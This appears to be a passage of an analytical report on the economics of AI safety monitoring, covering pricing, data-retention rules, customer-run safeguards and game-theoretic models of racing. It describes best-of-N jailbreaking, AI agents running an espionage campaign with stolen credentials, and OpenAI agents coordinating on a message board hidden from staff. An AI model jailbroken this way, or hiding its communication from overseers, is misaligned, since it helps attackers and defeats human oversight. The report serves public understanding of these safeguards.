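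OpenAI may have absorbed the cost of monitoring Astra because it expected customers to choose Anthropic's Fable if Astra were more expensive. But Anthropic monitors Fable too, and if its safeguards cost about as much, both prices could include the full cost of monitoring. Astra may also have been cheaper to run than Fable, in which case OpenAI could have paid for monitoring and still charged the same price. Nobody outside the companies knows what each model costs to run, so we can't tell from the equal prices which explanation is right.

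Price per token is also a poor measure of what customers pay to complete a task. Astra and Fable 5 had the same list price, but Willison quotes a finding by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, that Astra cost less than half as much per task for the same score on an index of coding ability. OpenAI could therefore have charged coding customers considerably more per token to cover monitoring and still undercut Fable 5 per task.

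Anthropic has since reduced its price. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5.1's price and Astra's launch price, though Anthropic still runs classifiers on it. Opus 5.5 is also 20 percent cheaper than Opus 5. Rubio-Licht wrote in November that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were matching or slightly undercutting one another on price. Competition and cheaper serving have affected these companies' list prices more than monitoring has, whatever they spend on it.

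Customers can pay for monitoring even when prices fall. If serving costs fall enough to allow a 25 percent price cut, but the developer cuts prices by only 20 percent because it has added a monitor, customers pay for the monitor by losing the other 5 percentage points. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes a similar point about price cuts in general, which may come from better hardware and fuller use of it, or out of the company's gross margin.

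Comparing two versions of the same model would be more informative. According to Sacra, Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. But a price difference between them could have causes other than the safeguards, because Anthropic restricts Mythos to trusted programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose members may be willing to pay more.

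### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives totals for computing, which Tully and Sacra report as follows. The adjusted operating margin excludes staff pay in shares and certain other non-cash expenses.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | 19% |
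| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | 15% |
| First nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 57% | – |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for a lower adjusted margin of 11 percent in the third quarter. He wrote before Anthropic filed its results for that quarter, which are the source of Sacra's 15 percent figure.

Anthropic's computing costs rose by about 10 percentage points as a share of revenue in a single quarter. A 20 percent monitoring overhead would have the same effect on a company that spends half its revenue on serving its models. But Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term capacity. Some of that capacity may have been used for monitoring, but the totals don't separate monitoring from training models and answering customers.

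If serving customers took half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $8.5 billion, a monitoring overhead of 5 percent of that amount would cost $424 million. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so customers gained more from lower prices than this overhead would have cost. An overhead of 20 percent would cost $1.7 billion, two-thirds of the quarter's adjusted operating profit of roughly $2.5 billion. Anthropic could absorb the smaller amount fairly easily, but the larger one would probably force it to reconsider its prices or how much it monitors.

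OpenAI had no profit in 2025 from which to absorb the cost of monitoring. Cape Fear Advisors puts its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of all its spending. These figures do not show how much of the computing OpenAI bought from Microsoft was used for monitoring.

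Neither company lists monitoring as a separate expense in these published figures. Under the usual accounting categories, the computing used to run a classifier on customer traffic would count as a cost of providing the service, and monitoring a training run would count as research. Salaries for policy staff might appear under either heading or under general administration. A company could therefore double or halve its spending on safeguards without investors being able to tell from the totals.

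Anthropic may also have had reasons not to draw attention to the expense while it was selling shares. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A separate figure for monitoring would show investors how much of their money is spent on it and rivals how much they could save by doing less.

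## What happened when monitoring rules put customers off?

In June 2026, some of Anthropic's largest customers objected to a form of monitoring that added nothing to their bills. Anthropic had decided to keep, for 30 days, everything they sent to its strongest models and every answer they received. These customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. Within three months, it offered many of them different terms.

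### Thirty days of storage

The rule took effect on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It covered Fable and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that sold them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without zero data retention, because the company already stored their conversations.

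Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older Claude models, but Anthropic did not allow it in any workspace (a separately managed part of a customer's account) with access to Fable or Mythos. To try Fable, the insurer from the earlier examples would have had to open a new workspace with data retention turned on and keep its most sensitive claim files out of that workspace.

Anthropic wanted the stored text because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version independently has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past a classifier that reads one request at a time, 500 versions have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A monitor that reads the requests together only has to detect that one account has sent nearly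 the same request 500 times.

Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to spot because each step can look like ordinary technical work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Under zero data retention, Anthropic still kept its classifiers' results but couldn't later compare the text of the requests.

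Anthropic employees could open a stored conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted conversations after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep them. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* said flagged content could be kept for up to two years.

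### Who held back

These precautions did not satisfy companies whose obligations forbid or restrict outside copies of their data. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* warned that the precautions were not equivalent to zero retention, and the difference was critical for anyone bound by American health privacy law, legal privilege or financial confidentiality. The insurer would have had to take the warning seriously because it handles medical records.

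Even a company that could legally accept the rule had work to do. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a company adding another firm that stores sensitive data has to notify all its customers and update contracts. It said that many of the businesses it consulted, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, though it didn't say which ones had stayed away.

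Microsoft is the clearest named case, as it sold Fable to its customers but restricted its own employees' use of the model. A day after the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft had quickly added Fable to its GitHub Copilot coding assistant and its Foundry cloud service, but not to the version of Copilot that its staff use. Staff could still use other Claude models because those ran under zero data retention. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft's lawyers were evaluating the new requirements and that the concerns centred on customer data and confidential information. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft told workers to use Microsoft's own alternatives. Windows Report called the restriction temporary.

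We can learn little from the first weeks about how many other companies held back, because the US government soon forced Fable off the market. According to JetStream Security's timeline, Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12 under an export control order and restored it on July 1 with the retention rule unchanged. Fortune (2026) cited media reports that Amazon researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing their questions, and had taken the finding to the White House. A company that put off buying Fable that summer may have disliked the retention rule or feared that the government would force the model off the market again.

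### OpenAI's offer in August

Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In a mid-August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its success, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to let businesses use its most advanced models with zero data retention. OpenAI accepted the safety argument for examining a user's conversations together. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

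Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the company receives a narrow safety signal without seeing the customer's prompts or answers. The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider release and a technical paper in September.

GPT-6 Astra went on sale two weeks after the preview. OpenAI had announced the system for its most advanced models in general, not for Astra in particular. But OpenAI's help page about interrupted chats refers to requests made under zero data retention, which implies that at least some businesses could use Astra on those terms. The August offer was for eligible enterprise and API customers, not for people on the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

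A bank comparing the two companies in late August therefore had a reason to prefer OpenAI that was unrelated to price or quality. OpenAI had proposed a less intrusive way to monitor, though it hadn't promised to monitor less, and few customers had tried the method by then.

### Anthropic's answer on September 1

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, the day it released Fable 5.1. It designed the system with more than 100 customers. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

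With EFS, the customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

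| | Zero data retention | 30-day rule | EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays after the answer | Nowhere | With Anthropic or the cloud reseller | In the customer's cloud account |
| What the monitor can compare | Single requests, plus past classifier results | Requests over 30 days | Requests over a rolling window |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic, without the text | A few approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff |
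| Who pays for storage | No text to store | Anthropic, on its own platform | The customer |

Customers had asked for the change in who investigates. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and they already employ people cleared to read such material. But those people now spend time checking the AI supplier's alerts, because, as Help Net Security told security managers in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

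Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and using it doesn't change API prices or rate limits. The cloud provider bills the customer for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out, but these charges should be tiny. A million of the insurer's claim requests, at 4,000 tokens each, cost $80,000 on Fable 5.1 and come to about 16 gigabytes of text. If storing a gigabyte costs 2.3 cents a month, a thousand writes cost half a cent, and moving a gigabyte out costs 9 cents, then keeping that text for a month and letting the monitor read all of it every day would cost about $49.

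Staff time costs much more than storage. If the insurer receives three alerts a week and each takes a security analyst two hours at $100 an hour, reviewing them costs about $31,000 a year. A bank with a security team on duty day and night can absorb that work fairly easily, but a company without one has to hire somebody or leave weekend alerts unread until Monday.

Having customers investigate works best when the customer is the victim, such as when a thief uses its credentials, because it wants to find the culprit at least as much as Anthropic does. A customer has less reason to act if its own employee, or an agent working for it, has broken into someone else's system, because reporting the incident could bring lawsuits and the harm has fallen on outsiders. Anthropic's reviewers had no such conflict of interest, but they knew less about what the customer's staff were supposed to be doing.

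### From the interim exemption to the November beta

EFS wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. For about 12 weeks, eligible customers had zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and nothing replaced the stored text. Anthropic accepted this gap in its monitoring so that these customers could use the models. In its risk report a few weeks before the announcement, it had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. Anthropic still checked individual requests, and large, well-known companies may be unlikely to attack anyone deliberately. But their credentials are valuable to thieves, and Anthropic had said that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

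Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that the replacement now let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses themselves. It was a public beta, a trial version open to eligible organisations. According to Pogorelec, it works on Anthropic's platform, on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and with storage from Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, so companies that buy Claude through Microsoft had to wait.

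In the beta, an alert is a Safety Case, a record that the customer's security software can import. It contains neither prompts nor answers, so an analyst investigating an alert has to look up the conversation in the company's own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The provider probably also supplies the computing for the checks.

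The 30-day rule is still in force. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the standard retention period for the company's strongest models, now including Fable 5.2. Organisations with zero data retention can extend it to Fable only if Anthropic has notified them that they are eligible.

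### How much business the rule cost

Anthropic thought the issue important enough to raise with investors. The risk factors in its *Form S-1* (2026) begin on page 26, and Mowshowitz points to a discussion of Fable's data retention issues on page 49. Companies use risk factors to warn investors about what could hurt the business, so the discussion doesn't show how much Anthropic had already lost.

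The third quarter, from July to September, is the obvious place to look for a loss. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent over the previous quarter, after growing by about 144 percent in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Much of that slowdown was to be expected, since a company with $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue can hardly keep more than doubling it every three months. In dollars, Anthropic added about $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Measured against the second quarter's gain, the shortfall was about $1.4 billion. Price cuts account for $600 million of that, which leaves around $800 million for the retention rule and all other causes combined.

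The second quarter is an arbitrary benchmark, because without the rule Fable might have made the third quarter better. Another estimate starts from what the affected customers would have spent without the rule. They could still use Claude, but they couldn't move work to Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token as Opus 5. If customers with zero data retention brought in 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue in July and August, before the exemption, and would have moved a third of their work from Opus to Fable, Anthropic lost about $190 million. If they brought in 20 percent, it lost about $740 million.

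These shares are guesses, and the result depends almost entirely on them. The loss would be larger if some customers also moved existing work to OpenAI. It would be smaller if Anthropic was short of computing, because other customers would have used the capacity the banks left free. Its heavy spending on short-term computing that quarter suggests it had plenty of demand.

Monthly figures give a rough idea of when Anthropic's growth slowed. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, starts from an annual revenue rate of $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion for the month. Given the quarter's final total, August and September must have averaged about $5.8 billion each, which means revenue grew roughly 4 percent a month, compared with about 35 percent a month in the second quarter. If Anthropic measured the July rate at the end of the month, July's actual revenue was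 lower and the slowdown less abrupt.

The rule doesn't fit this pattern especially well. It was in force throughout July, but the sharpest slowdown seems to have come afterwards, and Anthropic had lifted the rule for eligible customers by September. Large companies can take months to approve a supplier, though, so lost sales in August could still result from decisions made in June.

Mowshowitz lists other explanations alongside retention. Astra impressed people, but it went on sale on September 3, so it can't explain a weak August. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. That could have reduced sales throughout the quarter among all kinds of customers, most of whom the retention rule never affected. It could also have increased the sales lost to the rule, since customers who couldn't use Fable had only the less popular models to fall back on.

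Seasonal demand is another possible explanation. Blodget accepts that August tends to be slow, but thinks it is early in the product's life for such a sharp seasonal effect, and would have expected growth to pick up in September. Blodget also suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to keep up with demand, or that companies were moving some work to cheaper Chinese models. Concern about cheaper models predated the retention rule. A week before the rule began, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential".

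The rule was probably a minor cause of the slowdown, costing hundreds of millions of dollars for the quarter. Anthropic's conduct suggests it feared larger losses later. It announced a replacement 12 weeks after the rule took effect and gave up the stored text for eligible customers before the replacement worked. A bank that builds its systems around Astra because it can't use Fable may stay with OpenAI for years, and the third-quarter accounts don't include the future revenue Anthropic would lose.

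### What large customers got, and small ones didn't

The large customers negotiated control over their data rather than a lower price, and in return they took on the cost of storage and of investigating alerts. Anthropic still pays to develop the detection system and, on its own platform, to run it. API prices are the same with or without EFS, so that expense either reduces Anthropic's margin or is covered by the prices all its customers pay, including those who can't use EFS.

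Nothing changed for most small customers on June 9, because they had never had zero data retention, which Anthropic grants only to enterprise API customers it approves. The 30-day rule briefly put the largest banks on terms more like those a ten-person law firm already had. The banks then negotiated their way out of the rule, while the law firm, whose duty of confidentiality is just as strict, kept the same terms.

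Such a firm can apply for EFS. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page with the application form, says that Anthropic will first confirm an applicant's eligibility and that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. If accepted, the firm can afford the storage, but it needs someone who understands the alerts. Under the standard terms, Anthropic's reviewers handle the alerts at no extra charge, so a small firm with less sensitive data may be better off without EFS.

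Some smaller companies could benefit from their customers' bargaining power. Rogo, which supplies AI to financial institutions, and Factory, which handles its customers' code, both endorsed EFS in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic said it was also working to support other companies' products when those companies' customers are eligible. A small software maker that sells to banks may therefore get terms that an equally small company selling to local clinics does not get.

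## Does spending more on safety win or lose business?

The dispute over data retention showed that a developer can lose sales over a safeguard even when it adds nothing to the customer's bill. Spending on safety could still pay for itself if it won other customers, prevented expensive accidents or led rivals to spend as much. That seems to depend more on whom a safeguard protects and how long it delays a release than on how much computing it uses.

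Anthropic is the best-known advocate of the hopeful view that spending more on safety wins business. When it published its first safety policy in 2023, it wanted to start a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later judged this a partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argues that safety measures also help companies keep staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he says OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work that summer.

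The critics interviewed in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) think the rewards for speed will always be larger than the rewards for safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading laboratories have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some buyers consider safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he doesn't believe anyone can scale up AI safely.

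### Why developers in a race cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the standard mathematical model of the pessimistic view in *Racing to the Precipice*, which describes teams competing to be the first to build a transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends their model.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much the teams mind losing to one another. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

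Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. The leader can be only as careful as it can afford to be without making the second option more attractive, so it chooses:

s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

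With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 percent. Safety uses up a developer's lead in this race, so a developer with no lead can't add any without falling behind.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. These results support the direction of the model's predictions, but the experiment tested individuals in a simple game, so it can't show how strongly a company with lawyers, customers and a reputation would react.

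Monitoring a running service fits the racing model only loosely. It slows research only if it takes chips or staff away from it, and customers pay for AI every month, so there is no single finish line. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to the problem of safety overhead, because their developers buy computing and divide it between safety and performance:

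performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to spending, and θ measures how much harder a model becomes to keep safe as it improves. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of disaster starts at 10 percent. If θ is 1.5, the doubling raises that chance to 11.7 percent, even though the developer spends twice as much on safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 8.5 percent.

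Jensen and colleagues describe a high θ as a large safety tax. They suggest that the tax may be small or absent where the market rewards only safe products, such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. Customers likewise have a reason to pay for an AI agent that won't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from helping a stranger make a nerve agent, because a model without those safeguards can still summarise the insurer's claim files well.

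In their model, helping a careful developer doesn't always make the industry safer. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk by intensifying the race.

### Two developers deciding whether to monitor

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each decides whether to monitor its service. If neither does, both lose money through incidents. If only one does, it pays for the safeguards and loses customers over price and false alarms. Their profits, in arbitrary units, are:

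| | B monitors | B doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A monitors | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 4, B earns 9 |
| A doesn't monitor | A earns 9, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns more by skipping monitoring whatever B does: 9 instead of 8 if B monitors, and 6 instead of 4 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both skip monitoring and earn 6 each, although they would earn 8 each if both monitored.

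Now suppose some customers care about safety and move business worth 3 from a developer that skips monitoring to one that monitors. A developer that monitors alone then earns 7 and its rival earns 6. Each developer now does better by monitoring, earning 8 instead of 6 if the other monitors and 7 instead of 6 if the other doesn't.

If customers move business worth less than 1, both developers still skip monitoring, and if they move more than 2, both monitor. Between 1 and 2, each developer does best by copying the other. At 1.5, for example, a developer whose rival monitors earns 8 by monitoring and 7.5 by skipping it. If the rival skips monitoring, the developer earns 5.5 by monitoring and 6 by skipping it. Both would prefer that both monitor, but neither wants to start without evidence that the other will too. The same thresholds apply to a fine for failing to monitor.

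*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes what helps developers get out of such a trap. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another and if cooperation brings more to share (raising the 8 in the example). It also helps to protect a developer that cooperates alone (raising the 4), reduce the reward for taking advantage of it (lowering the 9), and make the outcome worse for everyone if none of them cooperates (lowering the 6).

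Developers that expect to compete for years can also give each other a reason to keep monitoring. Suppose each monitors until the other stops, then stops for good. A developer that skips monitoring then gains an extra 1 in profit this quarter but loses 2 in every later quarter. Monitoring is the better choice if the developer values next quarter's profit at least a third as much as this quarter's.

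The threat works only if the rival notices. A developer that values each quarter's profit at 80 percent of the previous quarter's would gain by cheating if it could hide it for five quarters. The threat also fails if one company is about to win a decisive lead, because the loser may have no later quarters in which to retaliate. (Developers could agree openly to monitor, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on.)

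### What buyers can't see

The customers in this example know which developer monitors its service, but real customers mostly don't. The insurer can compare two models' summaries in an afternoon, but it can't see how many dangerous requests each company's classifiers miss, and it may never learn of a failure that harms someone else.

Suppose buyers would pay an extra cent per request for a model they knew to be well monitored, and good monitoring costs the developer 0.32 cents. Half the developers monitor well, but buyers can't tell which, so they pay everyone an extra half a cent. A careful developer keeps 0.18 cents of that after paying for monitoring, while a careless one keeps all of it. Careful developers therefore have a reason to stop monitoring well, and as they do, buyers lower the premium towards zero. In 1970, George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market, where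 good cars are driven out because buyers can't recognise them.

An audit can restore the reward for spending on safety, provided careless developers usually fail it. The table assumes buyers know how reliable the audit is and adjust what they pay.

| | Careful developer's average gain per request | Careless developer's average gain per request |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.18 cents | 0.50 cents |
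| 95% of careful and 20% of careless developers pass | 0.47 cents | 0.21 cents |
| 95% of careful and 90% of careless developers pass | 0.18 cents | 0.50 cents |

The second audit is almost useless because nearly everyone passes it. Buyers also have to trust the auditor. Mills reports that independent safety groups face a trust gap because of concerns about their close ties to the AI industry and the investors and funders they share with it.

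In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk if they make companies put more effort into safety, but not to slow development, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Gan's model leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, so it can't show whether passing an audit would win business.

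Published incident reports are harder to interpret than audits because a developer can report only what it detects. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one detects 80 while the other detects 10, the more careful company publishes the worse record. Buyers who choose by the number of reported incidents would reward poor monitoring. The reports become more useful if all developers must follow the same reporting rules and outsiders test how much each one's monitoring catches. Counts of incidents discovered by victims are also easier to compare, since a developer can't lower them by monitoring less.

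Developers' safety plans are easier to compare than their results. Guidelight AI Standards graded five laboratories on their published plans for containing an escaped model, according to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. These grades measure what a company has published, which may differ from what it can do. A lawyer quoted by ZURB says that a company that breaks a very specific promise could face a claim of deceptive marketing. A developer with good safeguards may therefore not publish the details a buyer would need.

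### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The announcement made the pause visible to rivals and customers. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while customer products and other research continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

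A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a risk report that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Axios called this a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

Delaying a model's release can cost more than monitoring it. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a quarter and cost $500 million to serve. Monitoring that adds 5 percent to the serving cost would cost $25 million a quarter. If the successor model still arrives on schedule, each week of delay loses about $38 million in gross profit, so a two-week delay costs about three times as much as a quarter of monitoring. If monitoring adds 20 percent instead, it costs $100 million a quarter, about as much as a delay of two and a half weeks.

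OpenAI probably lost less than this in sales. According to The Next Web, Altman expected the pause to affect later releases, and Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release, but it hadn't published an earlier launch date, so the length of that delay is unknown.

OpenAI took these steps partly because of its July security incident, which shows that weak monitoring can be costly for the developer itself. Experts estimated for Fortune that investigating the attack on Hugging Face used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of inference, the same money would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of inference. The estimate excludes the pause, the work of rebuilding OpenAI's research systems and any damage to its reputation.

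Earlier monitoring might have prevented some of this. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and its agents had exchanged notes for months on a message board that its employees didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". If broader monitoring would have caught the agents, it could have been a good investment for OpenAI even if no customer paid extra for it.

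An incident also cost Anthropic money in June, when the US government forced Fable off the market. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the software flaws found with Fable were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, Anthropic lost sales over a failure that did very little harm. The cost of an incident depends on how a government reacts as well as on what happened.

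The third quarter's sales don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic made the better commercial decision. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, but didn't list OpenAI's pause among the reasons. OpenAI launched a successful product despite the pause, and Anthropic gained no obvious advantage from not pausing. But two weeks of training is a short delay, and any effect on sales would appear only when the later models came out. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

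### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Under the first version of its policy, it would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

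Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the difficulty a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that had paused could no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, in force since July, also includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

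- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
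- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment follows the logic of the racing model, since Anthropic gives up some of its lead to be cautious. The second resembles the range in the two-developer example where each developer does best by copying the other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and says such commitments can help if developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously. It has also said since April that it might pause in other circumstances.

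Competition seems to have weakened the promise to delay more than it has weakened daily monitoring. Anthropic said in February that it had introduced its stricter safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is consistent with how little extra computing its chat classifiers need. Its doubts about acting alone concerned the protections it had planned for more capable models.

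Gan's model supports part of this reasoning. In the model, three laboratories race through a critical period of development that lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing they use for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down somewhat, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. The model gives Anthropic a reason to seek a common rule, but it doesn't show that restraint by one company is useless.

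Some customers had taken the pledge seriously. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an engineer writes that he had built a workflow on Claude and recommended Anthropic by name, partly because of the pledge. He was disappointed by its removal but doesn't report switching to another supplier.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Sales should have suffered after February if many customers had been paying for the pledge, so it is unlikely that this particular promise was a large part of what they were buying. Demand for better models could, however, have hidden a modest loss of trust.

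### Models too dangerous to sell

Safety would cost a developer much more if it decided not to sell its best model at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this possibility, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

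OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

In the earlier example, a developer with a 5 percent monitoring overhead still earns $475 million a quarter from its new model. A company that withholds the model earns nothing from it directly, though some customers may buy an older model instead. But if a rival releases an equally strong model, customers have a clear reason to leave, whatever they think of the first company's caution.

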